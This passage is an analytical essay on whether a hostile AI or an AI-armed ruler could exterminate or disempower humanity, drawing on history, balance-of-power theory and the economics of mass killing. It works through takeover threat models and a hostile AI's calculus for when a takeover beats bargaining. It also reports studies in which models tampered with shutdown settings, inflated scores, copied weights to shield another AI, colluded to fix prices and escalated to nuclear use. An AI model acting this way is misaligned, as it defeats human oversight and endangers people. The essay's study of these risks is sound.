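Distance would barely weaken an AI adversary's ability to send information. It could send an instruction to the other side of the world in a fraction of a second, and a copy running in Singapore would be as capable as one in Virginia. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, and an AI could try to deceive, threaten or hire any of them. It could also harm people who never go online by disrupting the power grids, payments and deliveries they depend on for food and water.

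Physical force is different because machines have to travel. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones, including a base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones could not have flown a hundredth of that distance, so Ukrainian agents smuggled them into Russia and hid them on lorries, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. Operators then flew the drones by remote control.

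The lorries served as forward bases in Boulding's sense. An AI that could order parts, rent a warehouse and book a driver might do much of this without a body. But the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, needed trusted people inside Russia, and struck large aircraft parked at known airfields. Repeating it against millions of scattered people would be harder.

The number of drones is growing quickly. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Most still had a human pilot, though some could steer themselves over the last stretch once the pilot had picked a target, so they could keep going when jamming cut the radio link. Even if each drone killed one person, far more than drones manage in practice, a year's supply would last little more than a day at 3.7 million deaths a day. Their batteries also limit them to short flights, so somebody has to bring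 them close, charge them and launch them.

Ground robots have even less reach. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, but most stay in one place. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, or one for every 630,000 people on Earth. Mass production would greatly weaken the limit on physical reach, but robots would arrive where most people live and work long before they reached the mountains of New Guinea.

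The people hardest to reach by force are often also the hardest to harm indirectly. The islanders of North Sentinel, in the Indian Ocean, hunt and fish for their food and drive visitors away with arrows. No cyberattack could cut off their supplies, and an AI that wanted to kill them would have to send a ship, an aircraft or a person. They may number only a hundred or so, perhaps too few to rebuild the species alone, but many millions of people elsewhere grow most of what they eat. Disease is the main exception, because it can spread from person to person without the attacker having to transport it.

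The evidence from the Holocaust is less reassuring about everyone else. Many Jews survived because the occupiers depended on local officials who stalled, or because the police could not find them. AI is well suited to removing both obstacles. It could combine phone records, camera footage and satellite images into a register far better than the Dutch population register the occupiers used, and it could do the administrative work of deportation without local officials. It would have had more trouble reaching the refugees in the Soviet interior, because distance and the Soviet army protected them.

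An AI-armed ruler would gain the most from such a register, because the ruler would already have the police, aircraft and roads to act on it. Inside the country, physical reach might hardly limit the killing. Abroad, the ruler's drones would be as limited in range as anyone else's and would have to get past other states' defences.

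## Rivals, coalitions and defeat

Rival states can join forces to destroy an attacker as well as keep it out. According to the theory of the *balance of power*, when one state grows strong enough to threaten the independence of the others, they usually build up their own armies, copy its methods and ally against it. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the best-known modern version of the theory, thought that dominance had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". If he was right, an attempt to conquer the world would lead other states to form a coalition and stop it.

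Modern European history fits the theory well. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon, Kaiser Wilhelm II and Hitler. But scholars built the theory largely from that same history, so Europe is a poor test of it.

### How often one power has won

In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested the theory on other parts of the world with eight case studies, from the Assyrian empire around 900 BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century. One state repeatedly came to dominate the others, meaning that it effectively controlled their foreign policy.

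Eight cases are enough to disprove a universal law, but not to show how often domination happens. In the book's wider survey of more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, according to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019). Europe was unusual in never falling under a single power. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and also found strong evidence against treating balance as the normal condition.

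Coalitions fail partly because resisting a rising power is a heavy burden and benefits everyone, so each state is tempted to leave the fighting to others. A weak neighbour may submit early to get better terms, and a distant state may help the aggressor for a share of the spoils. In the third century BC the kingdom of Qin exploited this by bribing ministers of Qi, its most distant rival. Qi stood aside while Qin conquered the other Chinese kingdoms, then surrendered almost without a fight in 221 BC.

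Kaufman and colleagues suggest that one power is more likely to dominate when it can govern conquered territory well enough to draw strength from it, and less likely when new powers can enter from outside the system, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. Both conditions now look worse for defenders, because AI surveillance could make conquered people easier to govern, and no new powers can enter from outside a system that already covers the whole Earth.

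Still, each of these dominant powers ruled only a region. Rivals have often failed to stop an empire from forming, but none has yet eliminated all its rivals. Rome never conquered Parthia, its rival to the east, and China's emperors mostly accepted tribute from Korea and Vietnam instead of annexing them.

### Three defeats that ended a mass killing

Defeat ended 11 of the 43 mass atrocities since 1945 that Conley and Hazlett studied, including the killing in Cambodia and Rwanda. It also ended the Holocaust.

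Germany had murdered about 6 million Jews by the time it surrendered in May 1945. Most of them were dead by early 1943, when the Soviet army was still fighting deep inside its own country. The Allies publicly condemned the extermination in December 1942 and promised to punish those responsible, but they were not fighting the war to stop it. In 1944 the American War Department rejected requests to bomb the railways to Auschwitz, arguing that this would divert aircraft from more important operations. Soviet soldiers found about 7,000 prisoners alive when they reached the camp in January 1945.

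The Allies probably saved many more Jews by halting Germany's advance than by liberating camps. In January 1942, German officials meeting at Wannsee worked from a list of 11 million Jews, including 330,000 in England and 18,000 in Switzerland. Later that year, the British army stopped German forces in Egypt before they could reach roughly half a million Jews in Palestine.

In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge had caused about 1.67 million deaths before Vietnam overthrew them in January 1979. Vietnam had its own reasons to invade and justified the invasion as self-defence. Khmer Rouge forces had raided its territory repeatedly, and in April 1978 they killed more than 3,000 people in and around the village of Ba Chúc. Rival powers also helped the Khmer Rouge. China had armed them, and it attacked Vietnam weeks after their regime fell. The United States and many of its allies voted to let them keep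 Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army made up largely of Tutsi exiles, had the strongest claim to be fighting to stop a genocide. It had been at war with the government since 1990, and it resumed its advance within days of the first massacres in April 1994. It controlled most of the country by mid-July, but by then the killers had murdered at least half a million people. The rebels said they wanted to end the slaughter, and their soldiers did rescue many Tutsi, but Human Rights Watch concluded that their commanders put winning the war ahead of saving lives and opposed a larger United Nations force that might have interfered with their campaign.

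The rebels also killed tens of thousands of civilians. In 1996, as Rwanda's new army, they pursued the defeated killers into Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and massacred refugees there. The World Peace Foundation warns that armed interventions on one side of a conflict sometimes contribute to further atrocities.

In all three cases, the victors arrived after most of the victims they might have saved were dead. In two cases, they came mainly because the killers had also attacked them. A regime that murders its own people and leaves its neighbours alone may never face a foreign coalition, and no foreign army ended the famines under Stalin and Mao. Someone who tried to kill all of humanity would give every state a reason to fight, but that would help only if states recognised the danger while they could still win.

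### Rivalry as a cause of mass death

The war that ended the Holocaust killed about 73 million people, some twelve times the number of Jews Germany murdered. Germany and Japan killed many millions of those people in countries they had occupied, so resistance to Hitler did not cause all the deaths. The two countries would probably have killed more people if nobody had fought back. But Germany also reached most of its victims through conquest. Only about half a million Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took power, compared with more than 3 million in Poland.

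The First World War is a clearer case of rivalry causing death. Alliances meant to keep the great powers in balance helped turn a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a war that killed about 15 million people, even though no major power entered it to exterminate anyone.

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases over the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. That proportion depends on which rivalries the researchers included, so it is not a forecast. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three ancient systems, argues that systems with three great powers are more warlike than those with two or with many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, but if one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it has.

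One of those ancient systems was China's Three Kingdoms, whose wars have the highest death toll in the table. Those wars followed the collapse of the Han dynasty, which had ruled a united China. The An Lushan rebellion and the Taiping war also happened while a Chinese empire was losing control of its territory. So one dominant power can keep the peace for generations, but its breakdown can be as deadly as a war between great powers.

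Rivalry has therefore been a poor way to limit death tolls, but it has worked better at preventing a takeover. Preventing a takeover may matter more for humanity's survival, because people recovered from both world wars but could not recover from a permanent ruler who wanted them dead. This argument is weaker now that rivalry has also produced thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Why an AI adversary might face rivals

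Several companies are close to the front of AI development. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, with a Google model just behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best model that anyone can download performed about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. If one company's model turned against people, they would have other models of similar ability to use against it.

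Those other models might also have their own reasons to resist. An AI that wanted to fill the Earth with one kind of machine would threaten an AI that wanted the same resources for something else.

Even an AI with hostile aims might prefer to bargain if a takeover could fail. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and a peaceful agreement at 60. It should choose the agreement unless it thinks the takeover has more than a 60 percent chance of success. Every independent AI that might expose the plot or fight back reduces that chance. People could reduce it further by promising rewards to AIs that report each other, provided the AIs trusted them to keep the promise.

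This reasoning is less reassuring if the AI would gain little from an agreement, or if it could recruit the other AIs. It also assumes that AIs would be rational, which Levin doubts.

### Why different AIs might work together

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, but their models do not necessarily share that goal. Copies of a single model are even less likely to be rivals. If a hostile model were also the most widely used, many of the systems people relied on for defence might be copies of it.

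Models may also deal more easily with each other than with people. In a 2025 *PNAS* study by Walter Laurito and colleagues, models chose between products, academic papers and films based on short descriptions, and they picked items with AI-written descriptions more often than human raters did. This could give AI sellers an advantage over human ones without any model intending it. The bias doesn't show that models are loyal to each other, though, and it may only reflect a preference for the style.

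In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues found something closer to loyalty between AI models. They gave seven models, from several companies, tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI being shut down. Without being told to protect the other AI, the models sometimes inflated its test scores, tampered with the shutdown settings or copied its weights to another machine. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been imitating stories about friendship. An AI that protects another for that reason could still obstruct people trying to stop a dangerous system.

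In other tests, AI models have both cooperated with their rivals and betrayed them. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to do whatever it took to make money, persuaded its competitors to fix prices. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and sold stock at a large mark-up to one that had run short. Members of human cartels also cheat one another, and the cartels often collapse as a result.

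People could take advantage of that mistrust, but AIs might have ways to overcome it that human conspirators lack. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that served both their aims. Nobody has shown that current models can do this reliably. An alliance would also not have to last long, because once people had lost control, quarrels between the AIs would come too late to restore it.

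### A lead that grows

Rivals can check a power only if they remain strong enough to resist it. Amodei argues that defences against powerful AI, such as drones that fight drones, will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. He compares a war between a country with such AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He particularly fears that whoever leads in AI could use each generation to design the next and become harder and harder to catch.

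A short delay can already make a large difference. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, is doubling every 3.6 months. This estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR, which tests AI models. At that rate, models from a developer six months behind could handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's models could.

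If progress sped up until the doubling time was 1.8 months, the same six-month delay would leave the follower's models able to handle tasks only a tenth as long. This would be true even if rivals also used AI in their research, because the same delay matters more when everyone moves faster. If only the leader sped up, the gap would grow every month. However, these ratios measure the length of mostly software tasks, and being able to complete tasks ten times as long would not give the leader ten times as many drones.

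The leading developers have given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI performs about a quarter of the company's research and development, as reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The company put the figure at under 1 percent as recently as February. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

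Both accounts could be accurate, because they measure different things. If AI finished 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. It might not speed up at all if researchers were mostly waiting for computing power. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

DeepMind's account soon changed. In November its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's contribution to its own improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (Morris, 2026, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Improving Themselves*). He had a commercial reason to sound impressive, though labs worried about regulation also have a reason to sound cautious.

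Outside checks have not settled whether one AI developer is pulling away from the others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually broad access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other governments would struggle to form a coalition in time if they could not tell whether a developer was pulling away.

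Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips to prevent it from gaining a runaway advantage, and he hopes that the United States and its democratic allies can become predominant in powerful AI. That would be closer to domination by a coalition than to a balance of power. The coalition might hold back a foreign dictator, but people would then depend on its members to restrain each other and on its AI systems to stay loyal.

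Amodei also warns that even if several powers balanced one another, each could use AI to repress its own population. Cambodia's history suggests he is right to worry. Foreign rivals might stop an AI-armed ruler from expanding but do nothing for the people already under his control.

### People in a war between AIs

A war between AIs could help people by giving them time and bargaining power. While AIs still needed power stations, factories and technicians, each side would have a reason to offer people protection in return for their help. A weaker AI might reveal the stronger one's plans. If the AIs were evenly matched, people's help might decide which one won.

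People could also suffer heavy losses without being anyone's target. AIs that run in data centres would have good reason to attack each other's electricity, communications and supply routes, and people depend on the same systems for water, food and medicine. As Christiano feared, both sides might be unable to spare them. An AI might also attack people because they were helping its enemy.

The limited evidence on how models behave in such conflicts is discouraging. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had three models lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered, however badly it was losing. A model may take risks in a game that it would not take in a real war, but one that refused to back down in a real war would endanger its allies as well as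 its enemies.

Any bargaining power people gained would probably end when one side won. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of peoples in what is now New York State, kept much of their independence in the early eighteenth century by playing Britain and France off against each other. Both empires courted them with gifts. After France gave up its territory on the North American mainland in 1763, Britain needed them less. Most of the confederacy still sided with Britain in the American War of Independence, and when Britain lost, it handed their land to the United States in a treaty that did not mention them.

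## The value of living subjects

The Haudenosaunee did best while two empires wanted their help. Conquered peoples have often had a similar protection, because a ruler who kills his subjects can no longer tax them or make them work. Economists have worked out when this should stop a ruler from killing. In practice, killers have often ignored their own interest in keeping subjects alive, and machines that could do people's work would weaken that interest.

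### The bandit who stays

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also used his army against bandits, including a large band led by White Wolf. Most of the people he taxed apparently preferred him to the bandits. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), uses this case to explain why rulers spare people. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because he will soon leave. A *stationary bandit*, who holds one territory and keeps other thieves out, can rob the same people every year. He collects more in the long run if he takes only part of what they produce, since they then have a reason to plant, save and build. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because it leaves fewer people to pay him taxes.

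Olson's ruler raises taxes until any further rise would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. But Olson thinks the ruler is still more like a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, than like a wolf.

The reasoning comes down to a simple condition. A ruler gains from keeping a subject alive when

y > s + c

where y is what the subject produces in a year, s is what the subject needs to live, and c is what the ruler spends on controlling that subject. Suppose a farmer grows 500 kilograms of grain a year and needs 300 to live, while guards and tax collectors cost 80 per farmer. The ruler can take 200 kilograms and still have 120 after paying them. A million such farmers would give him 120,000 tonnes, enough to feed 400,000 soldiers.

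If the harvest fell to 350 kilograms, the ruler would lose 30 kilograms on each farmer. A patient ruler would accept the loss, because the next good harvest would more than make up for it. A ruler who expected to lose the province by spring would get more by seizing all the grain and letting the farmers starve. Olson makes the same point about confiscating property, arguing that an autocrat with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit. War can make a ruler care less about future output, because he is less sure which territory he will keep.

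A ruler whose subjects fail the condition does not necessarily have a reason to kill them. Olson argues that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves because a captive could not produce enough extra food to justify guarding him, but they could leave their neighbours alone instead of killing them. The danger is greater when the ruler has another use for whatever his subjects live on. If horses grazing on the farmer's land would be worth 150 kilograms of grain a year to the ruler, the farmer's 120 kilograms are not enough to protect him.

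*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson's article partly answers this. He wrote that autocrats' appetites for military power, prestige and territory cost their subjects far more than palaces do, and that Stalinist regimes took a larger share of output for their own purposes than any others had. But both dictators starved millions of the peasants who grew their grain, which a ruler trying to maximise revenue would not have done. Olson's theory explains why most rulers leave most of their subjects alive, but it is a poor guide to what a ruler will do when he values another goal above revenue.

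### When killing pays

A stationary bandit has no reason to share what he collects, but many governments have to. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when this might lead one group to kill another. In the model, two groups can divide a country's income peacefully or fight over it, and the group in power can choose to kill members of the other. The income comes partly from people's work and partly from natural resources such as oil. Killing people destroys the income from their work but leaves the oil, with fewer people to claim a share of it.

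A simplified example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a ruling group of 6 million people and a rival group of 4 million share $10 billion a year in oil money equally, at $1,000 each. If the ruling group killed a million of its rivals, the remaining 9 million people would get about $1,111 each, and the ruling group as a whole would gain $667 million a year. Against this, it would lose whatever the victims had contributed in taxes. If each had paid $300, the loss would be $300 million and the killing would be profitable. If each had paid $1,000, the loss would be $1 billion and the ruling group would be worse off. The break-even point is $667 per person, and it doubles if the oil money doubles. (The example leaves out the cost of the killing itself and the chance that the victims fight back.)

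This is why Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labour is unproductive. They also predict more killing where society is polarised and where institutions constrain how groups share the money. Constraints on sharing matter because a group that has to share gets a larger portion for every rival who dies, while a group that can keep all the money gains none by killing. Polarisation matters because a very small rival group can claim too little money to be worth a war.

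Esteban and colleagues tested the model with data on countries and then on individual ethnic groups. Both tests confirmed that resources such as oil, gas and diamonds raise the risk of mass killing. The second test is a useful check because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways that have nothing to do with the model. Even so, the results don't show that killers made this calculation. Oil also pays for armies and gives rebels something to fight over, and most mass killings happen during wars. Rwanda and Cambodia had little oil or mineral wealth, though both were poor farming countries, where the model predicts that the value of people's labour would protect them only weakly. Côte d'Ivoire fits the model better. Straus counts its cocoa economy, which depended on the migrants whom politicians were attacking, among the reasons the violence there never became genocide.

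### Taxing northern China

Around 1230, after almost twenty years of Mongol war in northern China, some of Ögedei's nobles proposed clearing out the farmers and turning their fields into pasture. They said the Chinese were of no use to the empire. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser who had once served the Mongols' enemies, told Ögedei that under mild rule the north could supply 500,000 ounces of silver and 400,000 measures of grain a year, as well as large amounts of silk. Ögedei let him try, and when the first full receipts matched the promise in 1231, he put Yelü Chucai in charge of the secretariat.

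Soon afterwards the Mongols took Kaifeng, the enemy's southern capital, after a long siege. Their commander wanted to kill everyone inside, the usual punishment for a city that resisted. Yelü Chucai argued that the best craftsmen and the richest families had gathered there, and that the army would have fought for nothing if it killed them. Ögedei agreed to punish only the ruling family. The dynasty's official history gives the number of people in the city as 1.47 million, which is probably too high.

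Much of this story comes from an inscription that a contemporary wrote to honour Yelü Chucai after his death, so it may exaggerate both his role and the danger. Nobody knows whether Ögedei would have emptied northern China. Still, Yelü Chucai's argument closely matches Olson's logic. The nobles thought the land would be worth more as pasture, and he showed that taxing its inhabitants would yield more. But he made this argument only after the Mongols had killed a great many of the people they might have taxed.

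Rulers' self-interest protected people's lives better than their livelihoods. In 1239 Ögedei sold the right to collect northern China's taxes to a merchant who promised to double the revenue. Such a contractor has no stake in the province after the contract ends, so he has the short time horizon that Olson warned about.

### Killers who needed workers

German forces captured about 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in 1941. Around 2 million of them were dead by February 1942, most from hunger, cold and disease in camps where the army gave them too little to live on. German leaders had expected to win within months, so they saw the prisoners as people to feed, not as workers. By autumn the war was dragging on and German factories were short of labour. At the end of October Hitler approved using Soviet prisoners in German industry, but many of the survivors were too weak to work. In February Werner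 Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained that 3.9 million Russians had been available and only 1.1 million were left.

Germany then forced millions of foreign civilians to work in their place, and by 1944 more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners were working in the country. The new policy kept some Soviet prisoners alive. But according to the historian Christian Streit, about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million captured during the war died, so well over a million died after officials had recognised that they needed the prisoners' labour.

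The prisoners were partly victims of a mistake about how long the war would last, but no such mistake explains the murder of Jewish workers in occupied Poland. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander there, warned that removing them would damage war production. He wrote that 300,000 of the just over one million industrial workers were Jews, and that about 100,000 of those were skilled. Himmler rejected the protest, Gienanth lost his post, and the deportations continued.

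In 1904 Theodor Leutwein, the governor of German South West Africa (now Namibia), opposed exterminating the Herero, partly because the colony needed them as cattle herders and labourers. Many settlers also wanted their labour. General Lothar von Trotha, whom Berlin had put in command of the war, ignored them and announced in October that his troops would shoot every Herero man found within the colony and drive out the women and children. Berlin cancelled the order in December, but most of the deaths in the desert had already occurred. The army then held the survivors in camps and supplied them as workers to settlers and railway builders. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 Herero and Nama prisoners (45 percent) had died in the camps by March 1907.

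In each of these cases, the people who decided to kill the victims were not the people who would have benefited from their work. The settlers lost labourers and the factories lost skilled workers, but Trotha and Himmler bore neither loss. Olson's condition assumes a single owner who bears the whole loss. Most regimes have no such owner, which is one reason ideology so often outweighed self-interest.

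Even an owner who wants workers may not need any particular worker to survive. Ships brought roughly a million captives to Jamaica, some of whom traders sold on to other colonies. When Britain ended slavery there in 1834, only about 310,000 enslaved people were alive on the island. Disease killed many, but so did sugar planters who worked people to death while the slave trade supplied more. A worker's life was worth no more to such a planter than the price of a replacement. The planters' need for workers kept them from exterminating their workforce, but not from killing a large part of it.

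### While machines still need people

An AI adversary would have a stronger reason than any planter to keep its workers alive, because the machines it ran on would stop without them. This is why RAND listed the ability to survive without people as one of its four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction.

Some parts of the system would stop sooner than others. Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model describes 54 days in which 16,384 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and people had to make a major intervention only three times. Around 220 of the interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory. If all those faults had been permanent, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year and half of them in about seven years. A data centre that nobody repaired could therefore keep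 computing for some time, provided it had electricity. A large part of the power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, because the grid needs fuel, repairs and people to restart it after a failure.

Replacing the chips would be harder still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Its most advanced machines for printing circuits each contain over 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Those suppliers need metals, chemicals and glass, and their workers need food. An AI that attacked people now would cut itself off from this whole supply chain.

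AI has moved much faster into mental work than into physical work. The leading labs already give it much of their coding and a growing share of their research, while humanoid robots are still rare. So an AI adversary might stop needing human programmers and researchers while still depending on human electricians and miners.

That dependence would protect only the people the AI needed and those who fed and cared for them. Suppose an AI could keep its supply chain running with 200 million people, which is a guess, but a generous one for a system that does its own planning and design. The deaths of the other 8 billion, about 97 percent of humanity, would not directly stop the machines. But the AI could not easily kill them while relying on the rest, because the workers would have families among the victims and strong reasons to sabotage the power supply. That threat would protect the majority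 more than their own usefulness would.

Wages would also give little warning that the protection was about to end. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents a simplified model in which machines take over all human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse shortly before the last tasks disappear. If the model is right, wages could be higher than ever a few years before human labour lost all its value.

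### When machines can build machines

Once machines can mine, refine, manufacture and repair everything they need, an AI adversary no longer has this reason to spare anyone. Some of this automation already exists. Driverless lorries have carried iron ore in Western Australia since 2008. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, and its factory can reportedly run for up to 30 days without anyone inside. But people still repair the lorries and the factory, and supply the parts. Nobody has built even a small group of machines that can reproduce itself from raw materials.

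In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate how quickly such an economy could grow. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double in number about once a year, and faster as the technology improved.

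If manufacturers shipped 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and doubled that number every year, they would not ship more than a billion in a year until 2042. This timeline may be far too slow, because car factories could switch to making robots and an AI adversary would need only enough machines to maintain its own hardware. It may also be too fast, because a new chip factory takes two years or more to build even with experienced engineers, and a shortage of a single material can hold up everything else. The estimate of one doubling a year also assumes that AI can already do all the mental work, so it describes how fast a machine economy could grow once it existed, not when it would begin.

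People could keep an AI dependent on them for longer by refusing to automate a few essential steps, such as restarting power stations or making the machines that print chips. But every company and country would gain by automating its own part. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that insisted on close human supervision would lose to competitors that did not. A country that kept human workers for safety might likewise lose to one that replaced them, unless both had agreed to keep them.

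An AI that planned to kill people once it no longer needed them would have good reason to treat them well until then. Olson's ruler is gentle because he plans for the long term, but long-term planning would not protect people from such an AI, since it protects subjects only if they will still be valuable to their ruler later.

### Whether trade would keep people useful

Some economists think people would still be worth something to machines that were better at every task. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to do. In 2024 the economist Noah Smith applied this principle to AI, arguing that because computing power is limited, machines would do the work where they are most valuable and leave other jobs to people.

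Suppose that in an hour a robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or make 10 repairs, while a person can assemble one board or make one repair. The robot gives up 10 boards for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the robot's owner gives the person five boards for a repair, both are better off, even though the robot is 100 times as fast at assembling boards and 10 times as fast at repairs.

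In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the gains from trade could help keep the peace between people and AI systems. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI that could earn money legally and keep it would have something to lose from a war.

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Forethought thinks mass production could bring the cost of running a robot down to $1 an hour. If that robot makes 10 repairs an hour, nobody who can get more robots will pay much more than 10 cents for a repair. A person who makes one repair an hour and works 2,000 hours a year would then earn about $200, while the World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The person would starve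 without some other income, despite still having a comparative advantage in repairs.

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that advanced AI could push wages below subsistence. Machines might also lower the wage a person needs by making food much cheaper, but people use land, water and energy, and machines could compete for all three. Smith accepts that this competition is the weak point in his argument, and suggests that governments could limit how much energy AI uses.

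That remedy assumes that people still control the government. In a sense, the whole trade argument does too, because it compares trading only with not trading, and a much stronger party can also take what it wants. The Mongol nobles considered whether the land would be worth more without the Chinese farmers on it, not whether the farmers had anything to sell. An AI adversary in secure control could make the same comparison for a city or a power station, and the result would depend on how few resources its machines needed to do the work of the people there. If that work was worth less than the land and energy the people used, the AI would need some other reason to leave them alive, such as the mild goodwill that Christiano thinks might be enough.

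Trade protects people better before anyone has taken control, while they still own and can defend most of the world's land and equipment. During that period, Salib and Goldstein's proposal might make a peaceful bargain more attractive to an AI, but it might also help the AI buy the machines that would let it do without people.

### Why governments look after their citizens

An AI-armed ruler could reach the same position without any machine turning against people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run the economy and staff the army and police. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, the more visible way that people control a government, and that it is easy to overlook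 because no state has ever existed without it.

They apply the same idea to ideologies. A movement that killed its own believers would lose its means of spreading, so fully anti-human ideologies were unlikely to survive long enough to do the most harm they could. AI systems that could spread and act on an ideology themselves would remove that limit. The argument is a persuasive explanation of why such movements stay small, but the limit does little to protect people outside the movement, as the Holocaust showed.

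The *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, is the nearest existing example of a government that can do without its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues note that these states depend less on taxpayers and can use their revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, extends the comparison to governments that live on taxes from AI companies. It argues that such governments would lose their incentive to look after people, so governments should pass the new tax while they still have that incentive.

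The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on public jobs and services for their citizens, so the same paper is wrong to list them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Kuwait has spent heavily on the same things for decades while charging its citizens no income tax. But in Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich from oil while much of the population stayed poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So a government that does not need taxes from its people may neglect them or pay them generously, and the institutions it starts with seem to make a large difference. Few of these governments have tried to kill a large part of their own population.

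Oil states are also an incomplete test, because they still need people. Norway's citizens do most of the country's work and pay taxes on it, and the Gulf monarchies depend on millions of foreign workers and on loyal soldiers. A ruler whose machines did both the work and the soldiering would depend on people less than any oil monarch does.

In the model of Esteban and colleagues, AI profits would work much like oil money. They would continue after the victims were dead, and the automation that produced them would make most people's labour less valuable. Both effects raise the incentive to kill. The model also suggests that people may be in the most danger where rival groups have to share a very large income that none of them earns, rather than under an absolute ruler, who can keep the profits without killing anyone. Equal payments to everyone from AI profits would keep people fed, but they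 would also give a group that controlled the machines a financial reason to want fewer recipients. Whether anyone acted on it would depend on how much the groups already feared and hated each other.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence gradually, through many decisions that each seem sensible. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that their account depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks it includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. The expectation that AI will make people powerless could therefore set off a major conflict before they lose their power.

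Jedlička's objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to explain why AI surveillance and automated police would weaken them. The objection is strongest for the early years and gets weaker as machines take over the work. While an economy still runs on human work, a general strike can stop it, and workers who expect to lose that power have a reason to use it while they still can.

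If people did lose that power, neglect might kill more of them than massacre. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly while people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of the same resources. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually weakened themselves. China's leaders retreated from the Great Leap Forward in 1960 and 1961 partly because starving peasants could not grow enough grain to feed the cities. A ruler whose machines farmed the land could let a famine go on without weakening the state.
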